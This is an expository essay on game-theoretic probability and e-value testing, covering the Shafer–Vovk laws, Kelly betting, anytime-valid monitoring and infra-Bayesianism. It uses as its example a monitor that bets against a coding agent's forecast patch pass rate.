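For any t of at least −1/2, ln(1 + t) is at least t − t². No difference y_i − p_i is larger than 1 in size, so the logarithm of the account is at least ε × Σ(y_i − p_i) − ε²n. If the account never exceeds some limit C, rearranging gives

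(1/n) × Σ(y_i − p_i) ≤ ε + ln C / (εn).

The last term shrinks to 0 as n grows, so either the account grows without limit or events eventually happen at most ε more often than Forecaster predicted.

Skeptic now splits the starting capital among infinitely many accounts, with ε = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and opens a matching set for selling tickets instead of buying them. If the average difference does not settle at 0, at least one account will grow without limit. To keep the gains, Skeptic divides each account further into parts and stops betting with them when they reach 2, 4, 8 and so on.

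Nothing in this argument requires the rounds to be independent. Reality can even look at Skeptic's bets before choosing an outcome, and the guarantee still holds. Shafer and Vovk apply the theorem to the Iowa Electronic Markets, where people trade contracts on elections. If trading went on forever, either the average price of a contract on a Democratic win would approach the frequency of Democratic wins, or a trader could get infinitely rich while risking only $1. (They are ignoring trading costs.)

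The theorem's lower and upper bounds on the pass rate also hold separately. Suppose an agent commits only to "at least 0.9". Skeptic can then sell tickets at 0.9 but cannot buy them. The selling accounts still work, so Skeptic becomes rich if the long-run pass rate stays below 0.9, but a pass rate of 0.99 would not count against the agent.

An operator sees only finitely many patches, so how fast the capital grows matters more than whether it eventually becomes infinite. If the pass rate falls short of the forecasts by an average of d, a selling account with ε = d/2 holds at least e^(nd²/4) after n rounds. For a shortfall of 0.2, this guarantees that the capital has grown by a factor of 20 after 300 patches. The monitor that sold 20/9 tickets per unit of capital reached that factor in 20 patches, because its bets were much larger and its guess about the pass rate was good. Shafer gives a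 simpler finite law for tosses at even odds. Over 2,000 tosses, Skeptic can make sure that either the proportion of heads is between 45% and 55% or the capital has grown 20-fold.

### Cournot's principle

All of these theorems have the form "either the frequencies match the forecasts or Skeptic gets rich", and an operator cannot tell from the mathematics alone which to expect. To rule out the second outcome, betting theorists rely on Cournot's principle. Its older form is that an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen. Its betting form is that Skeptic will not multiply the starting capital by a large factor without risking bankruptcy. The two forms are equivalent by Ville's results.

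If operators adopt the principle for the coding agent, they should expect about 90% of patches to pass. If the monitor gets rich anyway, they should stop assuming that the agent's forecasts are good. Shafer and Vovk say explicitly that the principle is a hypothesis about a particular sequence of events and is not used in the proofs.

Pascal's calculation, like de Finetti's Dutch books, needed only a weaker idea of fairness, that Forecaster's prices must not allow a sure profit.

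Vovk (2023), in *Logic of subjective probability*, suggests judging how large a factor is by a scale that Harold Jeffreys, a founder of modern Bayesian statistics, drew up for comparing hypotheses. Capital between about 3 and 10 is substantial evidence against Forecaster, 10 to 32 is strong, 32 to 100 is very strong, and anything above 100 is decisive. The monitor's 21.6 would count as strong evidence.

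These cut-offs are conventions, and the principle can't be true of every test. If 1,000 sound agents each face a monitor, Ville's inequality allows about 10 of the monitors to reach 100 at some point. Operators therefore have to consider the number of tests when they set the threshold. A Bayesian can compare hypotheses without a threshold. But posterior weights always add up to 1, even when every hypothesis is bad, so a Bayesian can't tell from the weights alone when to look for new hypotheses.

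### When betting and measure theory give the same number

Frongillo turns the question of whether the two theories agree into a question about who moves first in a game. The game involves some payoff X, such as 1 if a patch slows the program by half a second or more and 0 otherwise. Skeptic chooses a betting strategy, and an opponent called World chooses a probability distribution for the outcomes. World receives the expected value of X minus Skeptic's winnings.

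If Skeptic moves first, the value of this contest is the upper price of X in the betting game. If World moves first and Skeptic can make bets of any size, World has to choose a distribution under which no available bet is profitable on average, since Skeptic could otherwise expect to win without limit. The value is then the largest expectation of X under any distribution that fits the prices, which is the measure-theoretic answer.

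Moving second is never a disadvantage, so the measure-theoretic value cannot exceed the game-theoretic one. The two are equal when the order of moves does not matter, a property called minimax duality. In the running-time example, World's best choice is x = 1/2 with probability 2/3 and x = −1 with probability 1/3. The average of x is then 0, as the price requires, and the probability of a serious slowdown is 2/3, which equals Skeptic's smallest stake.

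Frongillo proves that, under some conditions, duality holds for every bounded payoff over finitely many rounds. The main conditions are that each round's bets combine a finite number of basic bets with limited losses, and that every outcome has positive probability under at least one distribution that fits the prices. Like Pascal, Frongillo works backwards from the last round.

Without the second condition, an event's upper probability can differ from its measure-theoretic probability. Suppose x is between 0 and 1, and a ticket paying x costs 0. The only distribution that fits this price puts all its probability on x = 0, so measure theory gives the event "x is greater than 0" a probability of 0. But no number of free tickets guarantees Skeptic a payoff of at least 1 for every positive x. A million tickets, for example, pay only a thousandth in total if x is a billionth. Skeptic therefore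 needs a full stake of 1 to guarantee having at least 1 if the event happens, so the upper probability is 1.

This gap disappears if one drops countable additivity, the axiom about infinite sequences of events. Frongillo proves that if Skeptic can combine and scale bets freely and cannot make a sure profit, betting prices for bounded payoffs equal the largest expectation under some set of *finitely* additive probabilities. The gap would also disappear if x were rounded to the nearest thousandth, because 1,000 free tickets would then be enough. Deployed agents produce finite records with limited precision, so their developers are unlikely to meet a case where the choice of foundation changes the number.

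The game adds a betting strategy. Measure theory assigns probability 0 to many different events without distinguishing among them, but in the game Skeptic needs a different strategy for betting against each one. A developer can run such a strategy as a monitor. But Frongillo's general theorem proves only that a suitable strategy exists, so someone still has to find it.

### Beliefs that change for unlisted reasons

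The philosophical case for betting is strongest where conditionalization is hard to apply. Vovk considers a national weather service whose official record contains only "rain" or "dry" for each day. By the second morning, the service has also received readings from satellites and from weather stations around the world. Conditioning only on yesterday's rain would discard most of what it has learned, and nobody could list in advance every reading that might arrive. A coding agent is in a similar position when it reads a new manual. The agent may also change its forecast by thinking longer about facts it already had. The philosopher Ian Hacking objected in 1967 that conditionalization ignores the effort thinking takes.

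A Bayesian can answer that the agent should condition on everything it learns, even if no outsider can write it all down. Vovk proves that this defense is too permissive, because it can justify any sequence of forecasts, however erratic, that gives every possible outcome positive probability. For any such sequence, a larger probability model with hidden information exists in which every forecast is exactly the right conditional probability. So if an outsider sees only the forecasts and outcomes, any betting strategy that profits in the actual history would lose money in some other possible history.

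So avoiding a Dutch book over time does not constrain how forecasts made at different times relate to each other. David Lewis's argument works only when the opponent knows the agent's plan, as in the example of the flagged patches.

Vovk instead allows Skeptic a small risk. Forecaster announces probabilities for future events and revises them every round. Skeptic buys tickets at one round's prices and sells them at the next round's, and can never lose more than the starting capital.

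Suppose an agent's probability that a project will succeed goes 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2. Each change might be a reasonable response to news, so the sequence is coherent. But if Skeptic guesses that the forecasts overreact, he can put all his capital into tickets at 0.2 and sell them at 0.8, which multiplies his capital by 4. Selling as many tickets as the rules allow at 0.8 and buying them back at 0.2 also multiplies it by 4. Starting with 1, Skeptic has 256 after four swings, before the project has finished. This profit was not guaranteed, since the second forecast might have been 0.1. But Skeptic could lose at most 1, and multiplying his capital by 256 counts as decisive evidence against the forecasts on Jeffreys's scale.

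This test includes conditionalization as a special case. Vovk splits Skeptic's profit into two parts, one from betting on the next outcome and the other from betting on the gap between the new forecast and the one that conditionalization would have produced from the old forecast. If the agent conditions only on the recorded outcomes, the second part is always zero, and Skeptic only needs to test forecasts one step ahead.

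For the flagged patches, conditionalization gives a 0.5 chance of failure after a flag. If the agent moves to 0.6 every time, a Skeptic who suspects this can bet in advance on the overshoot and multiply its capital by 1.2 with each flag, passing 100 times its starting capital after 26 flags. If the agent sometimes moves to 0.6 and sometimes to 0.4, for reasons Skeptic cannot predict, Skeptic has no reliable way to profit, and the agent may well be responding to real information. This seems to me the right way to treat an agent that knows more than its monitor.

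### Two forecasters who keep disagreeing

Blackwell and Dubins gave the Bayesian answer to whether two forecasters can both be good if they disagree forever. Their theorem assumes that one forecaster has not ruled out anything the other considers possible, so it does not apply if, for instance, each gives a one-in-a-million chance to something the other gives no chance at all. Under its Bayesian reading, the theorem also describes only what one of the forecasters should expect to happen.

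*Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (Vovk, 2023) needs no such assumption. Skeptic bets against both forecasters, starting with a separate capital of 1 for each. Vovk gives a strategy which guarantees that the two forecasters' probabilities for the whole future converge or Skeptic's capital against at least one of them grows without limit.

Suppose the first forecaster gives every patch a 0.9 chance of passing and the second gives every patch a 0.7 chance. In each round, Skeptic takes the geometric mean of their probabilities, √(0.9 × 0.7) for a pass and √(0.1 × 0.3) for a failure, and scales the two means up to sum to 1. This gives a pass a probability of about 0.82, and Skeptic bets against each forecaster as if that were correct.

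| Skeptic's capital is multiplied by | Patch passes | Patch fails |
|---|---|---|
| Against the forecaster who says 0.9 | 0.912 | 1.791 |
| Against the forecaster who says 0.7 | 1.173 | 0.597 |
| Product of the two | 1.070 | 1.070 |

On each patch, Skeptic gains against one forecaster and loses against the other, but the product of the two capitals grows by 7% whatever the outcome. After 137 patches the product is above 10,000, so at least one capital must be above 100. After the 20 patches, 14 of which passed, Skeptic would have 9.1 against the first forecaster and 0.42 against the second.

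If the two forecasts for a round differ by d, Skeptic can increase the sum of the logarithms of its capitals by at least d². Two forecasters who both survive must therefore come to agree about the next outcome. To extend this result to forecasts of the whole future, Skeptic waits until the long-range forecasts differ by more than some fixed amount, finds a number of rounds over which the difference appears, and bets on those rounds together.

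As Vovk acknowledges, the long-range theorem applies only in the limit, and turning it into a bound for a finite number of rounds is an open problem. The forecasters can also agree and both be wrong. If both forecast 0.9 forever while 70% of patches passed, this strategy would never bet, and Skeptic would need the law-of-large-numbers strategy to discredit them.

### The Bayesian rejoinder

A Bayesian can accept every theorem so far and still object that the theory does not do the main job, which is to produce forecasts. Operators can use it to decide when to reject the forecast of 0.9, but the agent needs a forecast for patch 21. Vovk concedes much of this. He holds that data often justify rejecting a probability statement but, except in trivial cases, do not justify accepting one. At best, a forecasting method has survived serious attempts to bet against it, much as Karl Popper thought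 a scientific theory could survive tests but never be proved.

The monitor that reached 21.6 bet as though the pass rate were 0.7, so 0.7 is an obvious candidate to replace the old forecast. But a monitor that bet as though the rate were 0.5 would also have made money, ending with about 4.2, even though 0.5 would be a poor forecast for an agent that has passed 14 patches out of 20. Profit shows that the old forecast was worse than the bettor's, but the bettor's may still be poor.

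The Bayesian can also ask how Skeptic knew what to bet on. A Skeptic who is unsure can divide the capital among several strategies, as in the proof of the law of large numbers. The shares are positive numbers that add up to 1. When each strategy bets on a particular hypothesis, the shares act as a prior, because the total capital equals the Bayesian mixture's probability for the data divided by Forecaster's.

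I think this is right, but a bad choice of shares has different consequences from a bad prior. If Skeptic gives most of the money to bad strategies, it takes longer to expose a bad forecaster, but the chance of wrongly discrediting a good one stays within Ville's bound. An agent that gives most of its prior weight to bad hypotheses makes worse early forecasts itself. A developer who distrusts every available prior can therefore still build a monitor with a known false alarm rate, though the monitor may be slow to expose a bad forecaster.

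Building the forecaster is harder. Betting theorists have a method called defensive forecasting, which sets each probability so that a given Skeptic cannot profit, but the developer still has to choose the Skeptic.

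## Testing by betting: e-values and e-processes

The betting game doesn't specify how an agent should form its forecasts, but it provides a complete method for checking them. Shafer (2021) argued in *Testing by betting* that scientists should use this method instead of the p-value, the usual measure of statistical evidence. A p-value is the probability, if the hypothesis under test is true, of a result at least as extreme as the actual one. For the coding agent, the hypothesis is that each patch passes with probability 0.9. If six of 20 patches fail, the p-value is the probability of six or more failures under that hypothesis, which is 0.011.

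Shafer would report the monitor's capital of 21.6 instead. He thinks that people sometimes exaggerate the certainty a p-value provides, but that nobody forgets that a gambler who multiplied a stake by 21.6 may have been lucky. He suggests that a factor of 5 might merit attention and a factor of 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive.

### From one bet to a running record

An *e-value* is the payoff of a bet that costs 1, never pays less than 0, and has an expected payoff of at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. The monitor's bet on a single patch qualifies. It pays 7/9 on a pass and 3 on a failure, so its expected payoff under the hypothesis is 0.9 × 7/9 + 0.1 × 3 = 1. The monitor's capital after 20 patches is also an e-value.

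A bettor can test a hypothesis without a rival theory of the data. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, give the example of two researchers who tested random number generators by compressing their output with ordinary software such as zip. They did not have to believe that zip describes how the generator works. Random bits rarely compress, since only a few strings can have short codes. If the software shortens a string by k bits, the e-value against randomness is 2^k, so shortening it by 10 bits gives an e-value of 1,024.

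An *e-process* is a running record of evidence that is an e-value whenever one stops, as long as the decision to stop uses only the data so far. A series of e-values does not always have this property. Suppose the monitor makes a fresh bet of 1 on each patch, and the bet pays 10 if the patch fails and nothing if it passes. Each payoff is an e-value, since 0.1 × 10 = 1. But someone who waits for the first failure and reports only that bet will always report 10. The monitor avoids this by reinvesting its capital, which keeps earlier losses in the record.

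Reinvesting multiplies e-values. Researchers can also multiply e-values from separate batches of data, even if a promising first batch led them to collect the second. Twenty experiments that each multiply the stake by 1.2 together multiply it by about 38. When two monitors bet on the same patches, multiplying their e-values would count the evidence twice, but their average is still an e-value.

### Hypotheses that cover many pass rates

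The operators may prefer to test a looser claim, such as that the pass rate is somewhere between 0.85 and 0.95. Statisticians call this a composite hypothesis, because it covers many probability distributions. To test it, the monitor plays a separate game against each pass rate in the range. If it bets in every game as though the true rate were 0.7, the record of 14 passes and 6 failures gives these results:

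| Pass rate under test | Monitor's capital |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 649 |
| 0.90 | 21.6 |
| 0.85 | 4.2 |

The e-value against the whole range is the smallest of these numbers, 4.2. The largest would be misleading because it can grow even when the composite claim is true. If the true rate is 0.85, for example, the monitor's expected capital in the game against 0.95 grows by a factor of 1.53 with every patch. The smallest capital avoids this problem because it never exceeds the capital in the game against the true rate, whichever rate in the range that is. The same 20 patches can therefore discredit a forecast of exactly 0.9 without discrediting the composite claim.

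### Looking after every patch

An ordinary p-value test has a known false alarm rate only if the tester decides in advance how much data to collect. Suppose the operators look once, after patch 20, and raise an alarm if the p-value is at most 0.05. This takes at least five failures, which a sound agent has with probability 4.3%. If they instead calculate the p-value after every patch and stop the first time it is at most 0.05, two failures in the first three patches are enough for an alarm, as are three in the first eight, four in the first 14 or five in the first 20. A sound agent reaches one of these limits with probability 9.1%.

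The problem gets worse with more looks. For a standard two-sided test on normally distributed data at the 5% level, the false alarm rate is 14% with five equally spaced looks, 25% with 20, and 37% with 100. With no limit on the number of looks, the test eventually rejects a true hypothesis with probability 1. The statistician Francis Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954.

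The practice is common anyway. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. It also describes a well-known 2010 study of "power posing", which seemed to show that confident postures have benefits. The study's lead author later disavowed that conclusion, partly because the team had tested about 25 people, then 10, then 7, then 5, checking the effect along the way.

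The betting monitor can check the results any number of times. At the 5% level, it raises an alarm when its capital reaches 1/0.05 = 20, which takes three failures in the first four patches, four in the first nine, five in the first 14 or six in the first 20. A sound agent triggers a false alarm within 20 patches with probability 2.1%. By Ville's inequality, the probability of a false alarm is at most 5% even if the monitor runs forever.

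A p-value also depends on looks at the data that the operators would have taken but didn't. Suppose they would have run another 20 patches after exactly four failures, and then calculated a p-value from all 40. This possibility raises the false alarm rate of the whole procedure from 4.3% to 5.5%, even if five of the first 20 patches fail and the extension isn't needed. As Chugg and colleagues point out, it is often impossible to know what people would have done if the data had been different, but an e-process can be used without knowing this.

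The monitor's capital can fall after an alarm. If patch 21 passes, the capital drops from 21.6 to 16.8. The 5% guarantee for the alarm still holds, but the evidence against the agent is weaker. Operators who kept quoting the highest capital so far would have to discount it, because the running maximum is not an e-process.

### A prior returns as a choice of bets

The 21.6 depends on the monitor having guessed a pass rate of 0.7 in advance. A bettor with no idea of the rate could spread its starting money evenly over all rates from 0 to 1, with each part betting on its own rate. Its capital after the 20 patches is the average over all these bets:

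∫ r^14 (1 − r)^6 dr / (0.9^14 × 0.1^6) ≈ 5.4, where r runs from 0 to 1.

This is well below the threshold of 20. If the agent kept passing 70% of the time, the uniform bettor would reach 20.6 after 30 patches, and the 0.7 bettor would have about 100 by then. A bettor who wrongly expected a pass rate of 0.95, higher than the agent claimed, would have only 0.03 left after the first 20 patches.

The starting shares again serve as a prior, but a bad choice reduces only the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a bad forecaster. All three bettors have the same 5% limit on false alarms.

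Low capital is weak evidence in the agent's favor, because the bettor may have chosen bad bets. The 0.95 bettor's capital of 0.03 shows only that 0.9 fits the record much better than 0.95 does. A bettor who never bets keeps a capital of 1 however bad the forecasts are.

*There are natural scores* (2021), a comment on Shafer's paper, objects that there are infinitely many possible bets and that researchers need a reason to prefer one, based on the goals of their study. It also asks for real examples in which the assumptions behind the data are uncertain. Shafer's paper partly answers the first point. Any bet implies an alternative hypothesis, under which it would be the best bet, and a target, which is roughly the capital the bettor could hope for if that alternative were true. Over 20 patches, the 0.7 bet has a target of 21.6. The best bet for detecting a pass rate of 0.85 has a target of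 only 1.28, so the operators would know before starting that 20 patches are too few. The target can show that a test is pointless, but the operators still have to decide how large a shortfall they care about.

### How long detection takes

When an agent really passes 70% of the time, betting at 0.7 is best, even though it doesn't maximize *expected* capital. Staking everything on failure each time does, because the bet pays 10 times the stake with probability 0.3 and so triples the expected capital with every patch. But the first pass bankrupts this bettor, and the expectation is high only because of a tiny chance of an enormous fortune.

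In 1956 John Kelly proposed maximizing the expected logarithm of the capital. Capital grows by multiplication, so its logarithm grows by addition, and the law of large numbers applies to sums. If the true pass rate is q, Forecaster says p, and the bettor bets as though the rate were r, the average growth of the log capital per patch is

G(r) = q ln(r/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)).

The derivative of G is q/r − (1 − q)/(1 − r), which is zero only when r = q, so the best bet is the one that matches the truth. The maximum growth rate is

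D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

which is the relative entropy (or Kullback–Leibler divergence) of q from p, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. After n patches the log capital is about nD. An alarm requires it to reach ln(1/α), so

detection time ≈ ln(1/α) / D.

With q = 0.7 and p = 0.9, D is 0.154, and the detection time at the 5% level is 3.00/0.154, or about 19.5 patches. This approximation ignores how far the capital jumps past 20. One failure can only triple the capital, so the true average wait is less than 27 patches. A 1% false alarm rate requires a capital of 100 and takes about 30 patches, so a threshold five times as high lengthens the wait by only about half.

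A smaller shortfall, or a bad guess about its size, costs much more:

| True pass rate | Patches needed with the best bet | Patches needed when betting at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| 0.80 | 67 | 160 |
| 0.85 | 245 | capital shrinks on average |

A monitor that bets at 0.7 loses money in the long run against any agent with a pass rate above about 0.81, even though 0.81 is far short of the promised 0.9. It bets too heavily on failures and runs out of money before enough of them occur, so a monitor meant to catch small shortfalls has to make small bets.

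### Spreading the money when the shortfall is unknown

Operators rarely know the size of the shortfall in advance, so the monitor divides its money among many bets. *Optimal Priors for Betting Tests with Bounded Payoffs* (Orabona, 2026) works out how to divide it when the hypothesis is that a measurement X, which can take any value between 0 and 1, has mean μ₀. A bet of size β multiplies capital by 1 + β(X − μ₀). The 0.7 bettor uses β = −20/9, while a β near zero is a cautious bet suited to small discrepancies. A prior determines how much money goes on each β.

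Orabona proved that, for the best priors, the expected detection time is approximately

(ln(1/α) + ln ln(1/|β\*|)) / D,

where β\* is the best bet for the true distribution and D is its growth rate. The second term is the cost of not knowing β\*, and counts as zero when |β\*| is above 1/e, or about 0.37. For an agent that promises 0.9 and delivers 0.89, β\* is −0.11. By this formula, a monitor that knew the right bet would need about 5,500 patches at the 5% level, and not knowing it adds about 1,500. These are rough figures, because the theorem is about the limit as α goes to zero.

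The best priors concentrate much of the money near the zero bet. Their density there is almost proportional to 1/(|β| ln(1/|β|)), with an extra slowly changing factor that keeps the total finite. Spreading the money evenly over all pass rates leaves very little near zero, so the penalty for small discrepancies is on the order of ln(1/|β\*|) rather than ln ln(1/|β\*|), where β\* is the best bet. If β\* is a millionth, these expressions equal 13.8 and 2.6. With the uniform prior and other Beta priors, detection can therefore take an arbitrarily large multiple of the best possible time when the shortfall is tiny and α is small.

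Orabona also proved that no valid test can do better than his formula across a range of small discrepancies. This gives the choice of prior a standard that does not depend on anyone's beliefs. But it is a worst-case standard, and operators who have good reason to expect a pass rate near 0.7 will do better by betting some of their money on rates near that value. They can still achieve the optimal rate by keeping a fixed share of the money in one of the best priors.

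### Bayes factors, likelihood ratios and p-values

A Bayes factor is the number by which the data multiply the odds between two hypotheses. When each hypothesis is a single distribution, such as pass rates of 0.7 and 0.9, the Bayes factor, the likelihood ratio and the best e-value are equal, here 21.6. The uniform bettor's 5.4 is also a Bayes factor, comparing a uniform prior over pass rates against a pass rate of exactly 0.9. If the hypothesis under test is a single distribution, every Bayes factor against it is an e-value.

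In *Comment on Glenn Shafer's "Testing by betting"*, Vovk (2020) warns against using "Bayes factor" and "e-value" interchangeably, because they differ for composite hypotheses. Suppose the hypothesis is that the pass rate is 0.85, 0.90 or 0.95, and a Bayesian considers the three equally likely. The average pass rate is 0.9, so after one patch the Bayes factor in favor of 0.7 is 7/9 for a pass and 3 for a failure. If the rate is in fact 0.85, the expected value of this factor is 0.85 × 7/9 + 0.15 × 3 = 1.11, so betting against the hypothesis is profitable on average even though it is true. An e-value must have an expected value of at most 1 under every pass rate in the hypothesis, while the Bayes factor has an expected value of 1 only when averaged over the prior. On the full record, the Bayes factor is 10.5 and the e-value is 4.2.

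A Bayesian who trusts the prior can defend the higher number, since 0.85 was only one of three possibilities, but someone who does not trust it has no guarantee about false alarms. Still, Chugg and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, the best e-value against a composite hypothesis is itself a Bayes factor, for one particular prior on that hypothesis. In this example, that prior puts all its weight on 0.85, the rate nearest to the alternative, which gives the 4.2. The bettor can choose any prior over the alternatives, but that choice determines the prior on the hypothesis under test.

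Likelihood ratios have a different problem when the alternative is composite, because they are commonly computed with whichever alternative fits the data best, and nobody could have placed that bet in advance. For 14 passes out of 20, the best-fitting pass rate is 0.7, which again gives 21.6. After a single patch, the best-fitting rate is either 1 or 0, so the ratio is 1/0.9 or 1/0.1. Its expected value under the hypothesis is 0.9 × 1/0.9 + 0.1 × 1/0.1 = 2, so a bet with that payoff would be worth twice its price.

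Reading p-values as odds exaggerates the evidence in the same way. The operators' p-value of 0.011 would become a payoff of 1/p, or about 89, on a bet that someone could have chosen only after seeing the result. A fair payoff has to be smaller than 1/p. Shafer likes 1/√p − 1 because it is easy to remember, but admits that any such rule is arbitrary. It converts p-values of 0.05 and 0.01 into 3.5 and 9.0, and the operators' 0.011 into 8.4. Vovk gets similar equivalents for 0.05 and 0.01, about 3.2 and 10, from Jeffreys's rule of thumb. By either conversion, a result at the conventional 5% level is modest evidence. In the other direction, 1 divided by an e-value is always a valid p-value, though usually a conservative one.

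Chugg and colleagues compared these measures on 21 criteria from the different schools of statistics, including the following.

| Measure | Works without a rival hypothesis | Can test a composite hypothesis | Keeps its error rate under early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-value | Yes | Yes | No |
| Likelihood ratio (two simple hypotheses) | No | No | Yes |
| Bayes factor with subjective priors | No | Yes | Not in general |
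| E-process | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third column covers what matters to people who want error rates. A Bayes factor with priors chosen in advance means the same thing even if the experiment stops early, and a Bayesian may not want anything else from it. E-values also do badly on some criteria. For example, two analysts with the same data and the same hypothesis can report different e-values because they bet differently, which is why the values 21.6 and 5.4 differ.

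### Deriving the rule from axioms

The definition of an e-value limits its *expected* payoff, and it is reasonable to ask why the expectation is the right thing to limit. Koning (2026), in *Axioms for validity*, showed that it follows from three conditions. He treats an e-value of 1/α as a decision to reject the hypothesis at level α, so that 20 means "reject at 5%" and 100 means "reject at 1%". His conditions on which procedures count as valid are these:

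- Validity depends only on how often the procedure reaches each decision when the hypothesis is true.
- A procedure that can reject only at one fixed level α is valid exactly when it falsely rejects with probability at most α.
- Choosing at random, without looking at the data, between valid procedures gives a valid procedure, and choosing between invalid ones gives an invalid one.

The proof is short for a procedure with two levels. Let x be the probability that it falsely rejects at 1%, and y the probability that it falsely rejects at 5%. If y is 0, the second condition makes the procedure valid when x is at most 0.01. If x is 0, it is valid when y is at most 0.05. Plotted on a graph, these limits are a point on each axis. A random choice between the two corresponds to a point on the line joining them, so the third condition makes everything on or below the line valid. Any point above the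 line is a random choice between two invalid procedures, so it is invalid. The line is x/0.01 + y/0.05 = 1, which makes a procedure valid exactly when

100x + 20y ≤ 1.

The left side is the expected payoff of a bet that pays 100 for a rejection at 1% and 20 for a rejection at 5%, so this is the definition of an e-value.

An ordinary p-value breaks this rule. When the hypothesis is true, it is below 0.01 with probability 0.01 and between 0.01 and 0.05 with probability 0.04, and 100 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.04 = 1.8. Koning proved that whenever p-values and e-values differ on validity, the cause is the second half of the third condition. As an example, he constructs two faulty p-values, one that falls below 0.01 with probability 0.02 and another that falls below 0.05 with probability 0.08. Each understates its error rate, but if a researcher tosses a coin to decide which to report, the result is a valid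 p-value.

Whether this is a defect depends on what the guarantee is for. Someone who cares only about the error rate of the whole procedure, including the coin toss, can accept the result and reject Koning's condition. Koning also gives a different set of axioms that leads to p-values, so the disagreement is over which axioms to accept, and the derivation does not settle that. An operator who receives one of the two reports and knows which one it is has good reason to side with Koning, because the p-value in that report is faulty. Reading 1/α as a rejection at level α also matters if people choose α after seeing the data, which ordinary p-values do not allow.

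### What the guarantee costs in power

The main practical complaint about e-values is that they miss some false hypotheses that ordinary tests would reject. Ramdas and colleagues concede that safety may have this drawback, and the coding agent shows how large it can be. If the true pass rate is 0.7, operators who look once, after patch 20, and use an ordinary 5% test will catch the agent 76% of the time. A monitor that looks after every patch reaches an e-value of 20 by patch 20 only 62% of the time, even when it bets at the true rate of 0.7.

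In return, the monitor has a 28% chance of raising the alarm within nine patches and a 45% chance within 14, before the other operators have looked. If it has not raised the alarm by patch 20, it can continue. Its false alarm rate over the first 20 patches is lower, at 2.1% against 4.3%, because it keeps part of its 5% allowance for later.

Operators who check p-values repeatedly must correct for the number of checks, which also reduces the test's power. The simplest correction divides the 5% level by the number of checks. For 20 checks, the level becomes 0.25%, and an alarm at patch 20 requires seven failures, one more than the betting monitor requires.

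Orabona cites earlier proofs that any test whose total false alarm probability is at most α, however long it runs, has an expected detection time of at least ln(1/α)/D. For the coding agent, this minimum is 19.5 patches, the same as the estimate for log-optimal betting. So if a betting test has much less power than other tests of unlimited duration, that is a sign that its bets were poorly chosen.

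Some of the extra power of p-value tests also comes from rejecting hypotheses on poor evidence. In one of Shafer's examples, a measurement has a standard deviation of 10, and its mean is 0 under the hypothesis and 37 under the alternative. A result of 16.5 has a p-value just under 0.05, so the 5% test, which has 98% power, rejects the hypothesis even though 16.5 is closer to 0 than to 37. A bettor who backs the alternative loses more than half the stake on this result.

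Like the coin inspector's test, the operators' single look is equivalent to a bet. They pay 1 for a ticket that pays 1/0.043, or about 23, if at least five of the 20 patches fail, and nothing otherwise. Operators who are certain they will look only once can buy that ticket without losing any power. But if only four patches fail, they have nothing left to bet with, while the monitor that bets at 0.7 has 1.45 and can continue with patch 21.

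## Positions in between: sets of probabilities and reasoning by markets

Two research programs keep part of the betting view but aim to build agents that do more than check forecasts. Infra-Bayesianism keeps the Bayesian's hypotheses and expected utilities but lets a hypothesis leave some odds unspecified, as Forecaster can. Logical induction takes an agent's probabilities from a market whose prices no efficiently computable trader can exploit.

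### When no hypothesis is true

Infra-Bayesianism is a response to misspecification. Its founders, Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy (writing as Diffractor and Vanessa), point out in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* that an agent is always simpler than the world it lives in. The world contains the agent itself and may contain more complex agents, so no hypothesis the agent has the resources to compute describes the world exactly. Learning theorists call this situation non-realizable. The theorem of Blackwell and Dubins does not cover it, because the agent has ruled out what really happens.

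*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, a later introduction to the subject, gives an example of a Bayesian agent that never settles on a good approximation of a coin's behavior. The agent assumes that the coin has some fixed bias and considers every bias equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). But the coin actually gives 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. After 7 tosses the agent has seen 5 heads and forecasts heads with probability 0.67, just before 8 tails in a row. After 31 tosses it has seen 21 heads and again forecasts 0.67, just before 32 tails.

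A commenter on that post objected that agents can learn about things they cannot compute. Suppose a hidden function labels each network with the size of either its largest group of mutually connected points or its largest group of mutually unconnected points. Both sizes are hard to compute in general, but the agent can find out which one the function uses by asking for the label of a fully connected network, which is the number of points in the first case and 1 in the second. Someone replying in the same thread granted this but called such cases contrived, and thought it very implausible that anyone could specify a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and contains an exact description of the universe.

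Infra-Bayesians therefore let hypotheses be incomplete. A hypothesis might be that every other digit in a sequence is 0, with the remaining digits left open. For the coding agent, it might be only that patches to documentation pass at least 95% of the time. Mathematically, such a hypothesis is a credal set, a set of probability distributions that includes its boundary and every mixture of its members. Some theories of imprecise belief use intervals instead, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* notes that sets of distributions can represent these to some extent.

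Given a credal set C, the agent chooses the policy π with the best worst case:

maximize over π the minimum, over P in C, of the expected utility of π under P.

Diffractor and Vanessa call the imagined opponent who picks the worst distribution "Murphy". If the world is not hostile, the agent may do better than it would under that distribution.

### Betting against a predictor

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses a thought experiment called "Dutch-booking Bayesians" to argue for this rule. There are two yes-or-no questions, and all four combinations of answers are equally likely. Omega, a powerful predictor, chooses which question to ask Bob, a Bayesian. Bob can bet on yes, bet on no or decline. If he bets, he gains 1.10 if he is right and loses 1 if he is wrong.

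Bob assumes that his bet does not affect the true answer. Whatever single distribution he holds, it gives at least one of the two answers a probability of 1/2 or more. Betting on that answer has an expected gain of at least 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05, so he bets. But Omega foresees his bets and asks a question he would get wrong if there is one. Bob therefore wins only if he would be right on both questions, which has probability 1/4. His actual expected result is 1/4 × 1.10 − 3/4 × 1 = −0.475 per round.

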